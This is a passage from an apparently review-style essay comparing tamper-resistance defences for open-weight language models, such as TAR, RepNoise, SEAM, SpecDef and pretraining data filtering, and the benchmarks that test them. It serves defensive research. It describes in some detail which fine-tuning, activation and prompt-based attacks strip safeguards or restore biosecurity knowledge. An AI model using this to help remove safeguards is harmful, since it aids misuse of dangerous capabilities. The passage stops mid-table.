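Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so only accuracy above that reflects knowledge. In biosecurity, the undefended model scores 45.5 points above chance. After the average attack, the TAR model scored 10.2 points above chance, or 22% of the undefended model's margin, compared with 88% for RMU. General knowledge, also measured above chance, was 30% lower in the biosecurity version of TAR than in the undefended model. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 reduced accuracy after attack by 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also reduced general knowledge by 7.8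 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

Some of these results suggest that the attacks failed because they broke the model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where accuracy on the blocked subject stays low after an attack, general knowledge is also low, but they consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's problem. In a variant without the first-stage safeguard, attacks that trained the model on biology lowered its biosecurity accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%. TAR is therefore closer to a model that self-destructs than to one that fine-tuning hardly alters, and an honest user can trigger the damage if their data happens to contain some of the blocked subject. Data from a distant subject seems safe. Fine-tuning on economics raised economics scores from 59.7% to 64.7% and biosecurity accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

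TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past refusals) succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model. Before any attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. These results make TAR a poor choice for a hospital worried about losing refusals by accident. In the same test, jailbreak prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time on a RepNoise model built on the older Llama 2.

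TAR's protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulated in training. Against an earlier version of the method, one kind of attack brought accuracy back up to 58.7%. After the team added a short form of that attack to the training, accuracy reached only 29.7% under the full-length attack. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. However, developers can do so only before release, and attackers can keep looking for new weaknesses afterwards.

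### Repeating the same attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the released RepNoise and TAR models using only fine-tuning, within the limits their designers had set. They first ran the designers' attacks five times with the designers' code, changing only how the training data was shuffled each time.

The original RepNoise code presented the data in a fixed order, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results using that order. When they shuffled the data, the most harmful of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three attack strengths. For TAR, they repeated three attacks, two of which the original paper had reported as complete failures. The attacker's best of five runs exceeded 60% biosecurity accuracy for all three. The published numbers lay within the range of the new ones,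 so nobody had misreported anything, but the designers had seen some of the runs that favored their defenses more.

Chance differences between fine-tuning attempts matter more here than in most experiments. Someone who holds the weights can try as often as they like and keep the best copy, so a defence that holds on average may offer little protection.

The original paper's averaging hid a similar problem. It reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Both teams found that a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If two attacks reached 70% accuracy and the other 26 reached 30%, the mean would be 33%, which looks like a success, although anyone who picked the right attack would get 70%. Qi and colleagues argue that a security test should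 emphasise the worst case.

Qi and colleagues also doubt that either method removes knowledge. If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training on data that doesn't mention the subject should not bring it back. Yet training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions, and training on text from TAR's "retain" set, which the method was meant to leave alone, largely restored the TAR model's biosecurity accuracy. The first TAR model had scored at chance level on the WMDP biosecurity questions, but it got more than 45% right when the same questions were put in a different format, without any change to its weights. TAR's designers traced this to biology text that had slipped into the retain set. They released a second version without the fault, and Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on this version.

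The result for harmless data is discouraging because a resistant safeguard should most help people who modify a model carelessly. Tamirisa and colleagues' economics test had a more favourable result, so the loss evidently depends on the data and the settings.

### What the protection costs

General knowledge tests had understated the damage to the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the undefended Llama model scored 74.4%, while Qi and colleagues measured 1.5% for the first TAR model and 4.8% for the second. The second model's score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The knowledge tests probably showed less damage because a multiple-choice question needs only a letter, whereas a mathematics problem needs several coherent sentences, and the TAR models often produced nonsense. The second model also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

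The safeguard against weapons knowledge also weakened other safeguards. The model answered 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%, and 32.2% of another, up from 22.2%. Few hospitals would want a model that can no longer do arithmetic and more often helps with unrelated crimes, so most honest users would probably abandon the second TAR model, along with some malicious ones.

Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, they claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and report tests against 26 attacks. They explain that a software fault had overridden the random seeds, the numbers that determine how the data is shuffled, so the data orders used in testing were among those the model had already seen in training. With the fault corrected,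 resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied with the data order at 1,000.

The re-test used attacks of 1,000 steps, so it doesn't directly refute the narrower claim. But that claim is worth much less, because 500 steps is a short training run and anyone can train for longer.

### What safes are rated for

Qi and colleagues concede that these defences may still make attacks harder for some attackers, and that protection against harmless modification alone would count as progress. They object to broad claims. They argue that a designer should either test against the enormous range of ways people can modify weights or say precisely which of them the defence covers.

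The paper cites safes as a precedent. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The paper doesn't work out a rating scheme for models, but one would specify the kinds of modification allowed, the number of steps, the amount of data and the number of repeats, and would include the worst result alongside the average. Grimm and Wissel's checklist for ecologists covers much the same information.

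The comparison makes models look more secure than they are, though. A safe that resists for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring a guard in that time, but someone who downloads a model can work on it undisturbed for a year. Once one person has stripped a model's safeguards, anyone can copy the result, whereas opening one safe doesn't open others of the same make. A durability rating is therefore most informative about people who stop modifying a model early, either because they aren't trying to remove anything or because the work takes more resources than they are willing to spend.

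### Models that collapse on purpose

Later work has turned the collapse of the attacked model into the goal. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAM, which ties harmful learning to general damage. At any point in training there is a direction in which changing the weights most quickly raises the error on harmful data, and another for harmless data. These directions are the two gradients, *g*ₕ and *g*₀. A training step moves against the gradient, so a small step of size η on harmful data changes the error on harmless data by about

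−η × |*g*ₕ| × |*g*₀| × cos(angle between them).

If the gradients for the harmful task and for general performance point roughly the same way, their cosine is positive and learning the harmful task improves the model in general. SEAM trains the weights until the cosine is negative, so that each step toward the harmful task makes the model worse at other tasks. The objective has two further terms. One raises the model's initial error on harmful answers, so that an attacker has to train for longer and damages the model more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

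SEAM weakens a model far less than TAR does in ordinary use. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model learned harmless new tasks about as well as before. Weak attacks failed to make the model harmful. Under the strongest attack in the main test, its general score dropped below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, while the SEAM model's rose to 9.5% and its general abilities stayed intact.

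Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and report that no attack in their main series achieved this. One attack did in another experiment, where the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM's training had left out. It was the mildest attack, and it produced a harmfulness of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. That harmfulness is only just over the threshold and well below the undefended model's 27.1%, but the result suggests that the dangerous attack may be a mild one that does not trigger the trap.

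Wang and colleagues add that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, so SEAM gains resistance to modification by giving up recovery. An attacker still has the original download and loses only the time spent on a failed attempt. An honest modifier who triggers the collapse by accident can also start again from the original, provided they notice the damage. Wang and colleagues leave for later research the attacks that would most worry a defender, those designed to teach the model one harmful task while preserving everything else.

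In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) retested SEAM and TAR on versions they trained themselves. They found that simple attacks other than fine-tuning weakened both defences, SEAM more than TAR.

Other teams have also built traps. Wang and colleagues describe CTRAP, which trains a model to repeat a fixed word after harmful fine-tuning, and SDD, which makes good answers less likely as the attack proceeds. Token Buncher applies the idea to reinforcement learning attacks, in which the attacker rewards harmful answers instead of supplying examples of them.

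### Slowing training by shaping the loss surface

Another group of defences reshapes the error surface that an attacker has to descend. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard fact that training must take small steps where a surface curves sharply, or it will overshoot. The direction with the sharpest curve limits the step size in every direction.

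Suppose the surface has a curvature of 1 along the route the attacker needs and a larger curvature, *L*, in some other direction. A safe step size is then about 1/*L*, and each step covers 1/*L* of the remaining distance. The attacker gets within 1% of the goal in 44 steps if *L* is 10, and in about 4,600 if *L* is 1,000.

Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 2,000 and then by 0.003. But for a squared error, the curvature with respect to the second number grows with the square of the first, so it is a million times greater in the second model. SpecDef similarly enlarges the strongest components of a few of a model's weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter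 model takes under 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs hundreds of rounds of simulated attack.

The same paper proves that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training, and the researchers conclude that stopping determined attackers will take a different kind of method. They recommend slowing training to prevent accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to undo the defence. Even there, SpecDef as they define it slows all fine-tuning, harmless or harmful. That conflicts with the condition in the 2024 RepNoise paper that a defended model should still learn harmless tasks about as easily as before.

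The 2026 paper also tested older defences on Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how many training steps it took to restore biosecurity knowledge. At the gentlest of five training settings, TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps. At each of the other four, it was back above 60% within about 130 steps, and sometimes within 70. RepNoise lasted 30 to 40 steps at the same four settings. Domenic Rosati is first author of both this paper and the RepNoise paper, so the RepNoise test is not independent, though it is hardly biased in the defence's favour. The TAR result bears directly on the revised claim of hundreds of steps, though the test used a TAR version of a slightly newer Llama model.

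TAR has had the most outside scrutiny, from Qi and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, and the SpecDef team. Wang and colleagues compared SEAM with TAR and RepNoise, and found that most of the earlier defences failed under strong attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at best, while designers often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. It adds that longer-lasting defences tend to greatly reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency.

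The review lists dozens of further methods and notes that nobody has thoroughly compared all the types. Shared test suites such as *TamperBench* (2026) could narrow that gap. The review suggests training against a wider variety of attacks, and running the resistance training for longer or during pretraining. But it also raises the possibility that some kinds of knowledge cannot be put out of reach after pretraining, in which case the developer would have to filter the dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

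## Benchmarks that test many models and defences alike

Tamirisa and colleagues counted correct answers to questions about weapons, Rosati and colleagues scored harmful replies, and Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model also stayed useful. Nobody can rank the three defences from these results, especially since each team also chose its own attacks.

Tests by a defence's own designers can also miss serious damage to the model. T-Vaccine's designers, who were also trying to prevent harmful fine-tuning, measured a model's ordinary abilities only after it had been fine-tuned for a task. *TamperBench* applied T-Vaccine to Llama 3 8B and found that the model's score on a general test fell from about 0.4 to about 0.08 before any further fine-tuning.

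A common benchmark has to fix at least four things: the attacks, how hard the tester searches for good settings, the harm score, and the loss of ability that an attacker may accept. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats a guarantee of resistance as valid only for a stated family of attacks, including which weights each attack may change and the rule for its step size. The search for settings matters because Qi and colleagues found that merely reshuffling the training data could decide whether an attack worked. In *TamperBench*, with no limit on the loss of ability, the most harmful version of one attack lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 41 points, leaving a very compliant model with very little knowledge.

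### How TamperBench works

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues built *TamperBench* and used it to test 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with built-in defences, using weights released by the defences' designers. The benchmark includes nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful data, two train it on harmless text, and one changes the model's internal numerical values while it runs, without changing its weights.

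For each model and each of eight kinds of training, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. This came to 320 attempts per model and 6,720 in all. Searching the ninth kind would have taken too much compute, so the team ran it with settings from earlier research.

A language model then graded the replies to a set of harmful requests. A refusal scores 0, and a specific and convincing harmful answer scores close to 1. To measure general ability, the team used 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test across 14 subjects with ten options per question, so guessing scores 10%. They discarded any attempt that lowered the model's original MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth and reported the most harmful attempt that remained.

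For a model that starts at 45%, that limit is about six questions out of 140, so chance probably decides some borderline cases. The limit is also a better check on some abilities than others. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, conversation and following instructions usually fell too. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not track the MMLU-Pro score at all. An attacked model that stays within the limit can probably still hold a sensible conversation, but that is weak evidence that it could help in a laboratory.

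### Results against a determined attacker

All 21 models reached a worst-case harm score above 0.74, whatever their family, size or defence. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters looked no better. The University of Waterloo's announcement of the results, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), describes the 21 models as leading ones, but none has more than 8 billion parameters, so only the preliminary tests could support a claim about leading models.

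Small models scored somewhat lower, but not because they were safer. After the harmful attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. A score that combines refusals with answer quality is reasonable for judging how dangerous an attacked model is, but it is a poor measure of how well the safeguard held.

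TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks, lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model. Its general score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from formatting, because TAR failed to give the letter of its chosen option in 22% of replies. When a language model marked the answers more leniently, TAR's score rose to 0.24.

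The benchmark measures the permitted drop in score from each model's own starting score, so a successful attack on TAR leaves the attacker with a much weaker model than the same attack on the original. This hinders the attacker, but only because TAR had already damaged the model for everyone.

TAR looks much better on average than in the worst case. Averaged over the harmful attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model and 9% to 13% for the other four defences. A second automatic grader, a small model trained to imitate the first, gave TAR an average harm score of 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

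A defence called Triplet showed the same pattern in an earlier version of the benchmark, lowering the average harm score by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01. The average is a fair guide only to what an attacker with one or two attempts can achieve.

The earlier version also gave TAR a larger worst-case lead, 0.21 instead of 0.12. Several of the attacks in that version used far fewer harmful examples than the revised ones. The team has not isolated the cause of the change, but a resistance score depends partly on how hard the testers try to break the defence.

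### Results for accidents and weaker attacks

The worst result from 320 attempts is the right figure to use for someone determined to remove a model's safeguards, but not for a hospital that trains a model once on its own records and isn't trying to remove them.

The test in *TamperBench* closest to honest fine-tuning trains models on passages from books, with no harmful examples. This also weakened safety, though far less than the harmful attacks did. One defence reduced the harm score from 0.35 to 0.26. These figures are for the most harmful of 40 settings, which an honest modifier wouldn't search for, so a typical accident is probably milder. But when thousands of people fine-tune the same model, some will use bad settings without knowing it.

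The team also tried tuning the defences. They found the settings at which a weakened attack made the undefended model most harmful, then searched for the defence settings that best withstood that attack. They did this for a simplified version of TAR and for Booster, which trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. A tuned defence cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but on another the score fell only to 0.41.

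Unlike the main benchmark, where the attacker searches for the best attack on a fixed defence, this test let the defender search for the best defence against a fixed attack. The 0.07 therefore measures how well a defence can work against someone who doesn't adapt. That is encouraging for accidents, because a careless modifier, unlike a determined attacker, would not adapt. The evidence about accidents is still indirect, because the weakened attack used some harmful data. Developers also can't tune a defence against data that doesn't exist yet, such as records a hospital has yet to collect.

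Tuning probably matters because defences don't transfer easily between set-ups. The team rebuilt seven defences for other researchers to use. One, RSN-Tune, is meant specifically to stop harmless fine-tuning from eroding safety, but it produced no measurable benefit, even when the team ran its designers' own code. Others worked as intended against mild attacks. SDD, a self-destructing defence, withstood training on 10 harmful samples, and the model's general score fell when the team used 50 or 100.

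For accidental damage, a lower average is worth having even if the worst case hardly changes. Each person who modifies a model carelessly gets one outcome and doesn't choose it, and the protection works even if no one downstream knows about it. A drop from 0.35 to 0.26 would be a real gain across many such people if the defence left the model otherwise usable, though the same defence may be almost worthless against deliberate removal.

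*TamperBench* concentrates on defences that a developer applies before release, so it can't settle whether resistance or repair serves the hospital better. Hossain and colleagues reason that the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone apply a repair after release. That is true, but a hospital that finds its model unsafe would presumably apply one voluntarily.

### Measuring the whole course of an attack

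Most tests compare a model before an attack with the same model afterwards. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object that a model which stays safe for 400 training steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They trained 11 models on biology-related data for 500 steps, using four different attacks, and tested them every 100 steps. Their benchmark concerns dangerous knowledge, not refusals. Safety at step *t* is the share of the WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up their product over an attack of *T* steps:

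TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so the length of the attack is evidently scaled to 1. Suppose that two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and that safety is 0.75 while the safeguard holds and 0.3 once it fails. Both models end with a product of safety and capability of 0.18. The integral is about 0.40 for the model that fails at step 400 and about 0.21 for the one that fails at step 50.

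Multiplying safety by capability at each point in the attack, before adding up the results, also stops a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and capable at another. A model that is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, and perfectly capable but unsafe for the second, scores zero. Multiplying its average safety by its average capability would give 0.25.

| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
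|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last of the 11 models. The best of the three defences, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal values during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. It beat the undefended model by 0.005, but changing the batch size, a routine training setting, shifted the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model was also a slightly newer Llama. A gap of 0.005 is therefore no evidence of an advantage, although Dahlgren and Muhamed say the defence outperformed the baseline.

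TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it got only about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, as it sometimes did in *TamperBench*, and this measure counts unusable answers as safe. The overall score multiplies safety by capability, which keeps this mistake from producing a high score.

Ecologists have a similar measure, called overall ecological vulnerability. Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, used it on five species of North Sea algae, which they grew alone and in mixtures under rising or fluctuating temperatures. They compared each disturbed culture with an undisturbed control. If *D* is the disturbed culture's biomass and *C* the control's, the response at any moment is

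(*D* − *C*) / (*D* + *C*).

A culture with 60 units of biomass against the control's 100 has a response of −0.25. The vulnerability score is the area between the response curve and zero, so a larger area means less stability. Weak resistance, slow or incomplete recovery, and greater variability can all enlarge it, according to *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*.

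The tamper resistance integral doesn't compare the attacked model with a control. Experiments on algae need a separate control because an undisturbed culture also grows and shrinks, but an untouched model stays the same, so its scores at step 0 would be enough. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured those scores but did not subtract them, so an integral of 0.33 could belong to a small model that had little knowledge of biology to begin with and barely changed, or to a stronger one that lost a great deal. The integral measures how safe and useful a model is on average during an attack, which isn't quite the same as resistance.

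The integral also stops when the attack stops, whereas the ecological area can include what happens afterwards. Researchers could extend the integral through a period of repair to cover both resistance and recovery. They would still need to report the two separately, because different measures of stability can show contrasting trends, as *Accounting for effects of growth rate when measuring ecological stability* notes for ecosystems.

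Averaging over time is useful when an honest modifier might stop at any point, because the whole curve is then informative. It is less suited to a malicious user, who can save copies along the way and keep the most useful one. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that decline was uneven and that models sometimes recovered for a while during an attack, but a temporary recovery gives no protection against a user with saved copies. The important measure for that threat is the first step at which the model is both unsafe and capable.

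### Tampering without training

Both benchmarks mostly test fine-tuning. *TamperBench* includes one method that does not train the weights, but it was the only one whose settings the team lacked the resources to search over, so its relatively mild effect on the larger models may be an underestimate.

Two studies from 2026 looked at such methods directly. Kuo and colleagues got defended models to answer between 16% and 96% of harmful requests, depending on the defence and the set of requests, up from mostly below 10%. These figures are on the high side because, for some methods, a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 attempts succeeded. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports substantial increases in harmful answers from three models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developers had built in safety during pretraining. It recommends testing several kinds of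 tampering before release.

Protection against one kind of tampering doesn't necessarily extend to another. Kuo and colleagues trained a model to resist one of the attacks that need no fine-tuning. That attack's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but the rate for fine-tuning attacks stayed at about 77%. Adding the same training to TAR brought the rates to 67% for the first attack and 43% for fine-tuning. Combining defences therefore helped, but no combination reduced harmful answers to the level of an unattacked model. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the harmful knowledge that these defences leave in the weights.

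## Experiments on leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents before training begins, so the model never learns what they contain. A defence added after pretraining has to hide or scramble knowledge the model already has. Attacking a filtered model ought to take longer, because the attacker has to teach it the missing knowledge rather than uncover it.

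### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Suppose two models both fail 500 questions about dangerous biology. One learned the answers in pretraining and then learned to withhold them, while the other never saw them. Fine-tuning the first model on 20 of the answers may teach it to stop withholding the other 480, whereas the second model would learn only the 20 it was shown.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), like the RepNoise paper, starts from good evidence that fine-tuning rarely removes a model's underlying abilities. Elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return toward its pretrained state, also favours filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because that return does no harm if the pretrained model never had the knowledge.

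The second half is less certain. A model trained on ordinary biology may quickly learn what was left out, just as a biology graduate learns virology faster than a beginner.

### How the filter worked and what it cost

O'Brien and colleagues tried to train models that know little about the biology close to weapons development. They defined that subject using WMDP, which includes 24,453 scientific papers and the multiple-choice questions used to test TAR.

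A language model processed 15,231 of the papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. In the full version, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then checked each flagged document and returned the harmless ones to the training data. More than nine in ten documents never reached the classifier, so the process took little compute.

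The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text and instructions. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%.

In tests on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of those on the dangerous subject, but 42% to 56% of all the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes terms such as "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter also discards many ordinary medical documents.

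The most thorough version of the filter, which used the classifier in both phases, took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The added computation is this small only for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, because filtering the data of a finished model requires pretraining it again.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, whether or not the text was filtered. The models are weak for their size because the team trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions. It scored 53%, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. The team did not train any of the models as chat assistants.

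The questions are a poor test of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, three other language models all chose correctly when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored their models on the other 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

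| Accuracy, % | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| General knowledge | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The filtered models score close to chance when they rate each answer separately. In multiple choice they score 9 or 10 points above chance, about half the unfiltered model's margin. Some of that margin may come from knowledge in documents the filter missed, and some from skill at multiple-choice tests. Lack of practice with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the team gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra practice on other multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

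The general scores show no clear damage, and nothing like TAR's loss of arithmetic. The weak-filter model has a higher average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the difference comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it may be luck. O'Brien and colleagues say only that they saw no loss in *unrelated* abilities, and they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

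### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. Some of these models also had latent adversarial training. The team left out TAR, citing the amount of compute it needs and its poor results in outside tests.

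O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as these other defences. Their test was demanding by the field's standards. The longest attack in ten earlier fine-tuning studies they list ran for 3,000 steps, and most ran for far fewer.

They also fine-tuned the models in the same way on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working, as expected if the filtered models lack the knowledge and the circuit-broken models only hide it. This is the best result so far for the careless hospital, which could fine-tune a filtered model on its discharge summaries without teaching it dangerous biology. But the experiment doesn't show whether the hospital's model would keep its refusals, because these models had no refusals to begin with.

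Filtering did worse against an attack that altered the models' activations without changing their weights. Under this attack, the filtered models scored much higher on multiple-choice questions, but not when they rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack mainly improved test-taking. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts that contained example questions and answers.

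The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with plausible errors, or with nonsense about the parts of a cell, and mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of pretraining. At best, this slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on other measures. The models couldn't have learned true facts from false text, so the most likely explanation is again that they got better at guessing.

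The authors concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since an attacker can train for longer at little extra cost. They expect finding good training data to be harder, because choosing and preparing material on a real weapon takes expertise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which several of the same researchers wrote, also estimates that the computing for thousands of steps costs perhaps tens of dollars, but says it is unclear whether data is a real obstacle.

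### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model can also use knowledge it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the WMDP papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model.

Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

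O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document to give the model could simply read it. That is a fair answer if the document is easy to understand, but a novice may need the model to explain a difficult one.

The open-book test is also easier than real research, because each prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that knows little biology may be bad at finding such a passage, much as people outside a field are worse at searching its literature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no known direct test of whether this happens in large models. The question matters more now that models routinely search the web. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that web browsing substantially improved the performance of OpenAI's models on tests of biological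 risk.

This weakness helps legitimate users. A vaccine researcher can give a filtered model the papers it needs without retraining it. The provider of a closed model could also open a library of sensitive papers only to users it trusts.

### Why zero information does not guarantee slow relearning

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, whose first author is again Domenic Rosati, challenged the reasoning behind filtering. The paper measures information as mutual information, which is how much one can learn about one thing by knowing another. If a developer draws a set of harmful documents at random and leaves them out of training, the finished weights have zero mutual information with that set. The paper proves that this does not guarantee that an attacker will need many steps.

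A model with two weights shows why. Let its output be *f* = *ab*, let the attacker want an output of 1, and let the error be ½(*ab* − 1)². If the developer releases the model with *b* = 0, the output is 0 whatever *a* is, so the output holds no trace of the target. A training step of size 0.1 changes *b* by

0.1 × *a* × (1 − *ab*)

and leaves *a* alone, because the slope in that direction is zero when *b* is zero.

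Starting from *a* = 1, the step moves *b* to 0.1 and *f* from 0 to 0.1. Starting from *a* = 3, it moves *b* to 0.3 and *f* from 0 to 0.9. The two released models give identical outputs and contain equally little information about the target, but the second moves nine times as far toward it in the first step.

A guarantee that depends only on information must set the same minimum number of relearning steps for both versions, so that minimum can't exceed the number the faster version needs. The paper constructs a case in which the information is exactly zero and relearning takes one step, so no guarantee based on information alone can exceed one step. The two-weight model with *a* = √10 (about 3.16) is another such case.

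In this example, a model that starts from *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 never learns, although its information is also zero. From *a* = 5, the step moves *f* to 2.5, which is further from the target than where it began. An attacker could also leave *a* at 1 and take a step of size 0.9, which moves *f* to 0.9 as well, so rewriting the weights of this small model gives the attacker no advantage over taking a larger step. Rewriting can matter more in a real network, where one step size usually has to suit many weights at once. SpecDef uses the same freedom to rewrite weights, but does so to slow an attacker down.

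The paper also shows that a model can retain information after the harmful behaviour has almost vanished. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0. It takes one training step toward a harmful label of either +1 or −1, then 20 steps toward a safe value of 0, all with a step size of 0.1. The weight ends at about 0.012 or −0.012. Its sign still identifies the label, so no information has been lost. But the model is barely closer to the harmful answer than one that never saw the label, and relearning the label takes almost as long as learning it for the first time.

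The theorem is about guarantees, not what usually happens. A model can have zero information about one set of documents and still know something about their subject, because other documents may teach related things. In the one-step example, the model already has the feature it needs and only has to switch it on. The authors accept that filtering can still slow an attack, but say a guarantee would need further assumptions about how the attack proceeds.

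One of their experiments compares hidden knowledge with missing knowledge. They taught a very small language model, BERT-Tiny, to tell world news from business news, then trained it to lose that skill. Relearning it took 252 steps on average. A copy that had never had the news training learned the task in 75 steps, while a model with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. Here, learning the missing skill was more than three times as fast as relearning the suppressed one, the reverse of what the 500-question example suggests.

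Sorting news probably requires few facts that ordinary pretraining leaves out, so the result is weak evidence about virology. The two models also differed in other ways. The copy without news training got 34% right on the news categories that the other model had kept, while the other model got 96%. Still, the experiment shows how much of a head start general pretraining can give.

### The re-test of the Deep Ignorance models

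The same paper tested the actual models from *Deep Ignorance*, comparing the strong-filter model with the unfiltered one. The team scaled some of each model's weights up and others down by the same factor, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned every version on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and tested it on 100 questions they had held back, with three runs per version.

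| Model | Accuracy on training questions, % | Accuracy on held-out questions, % | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
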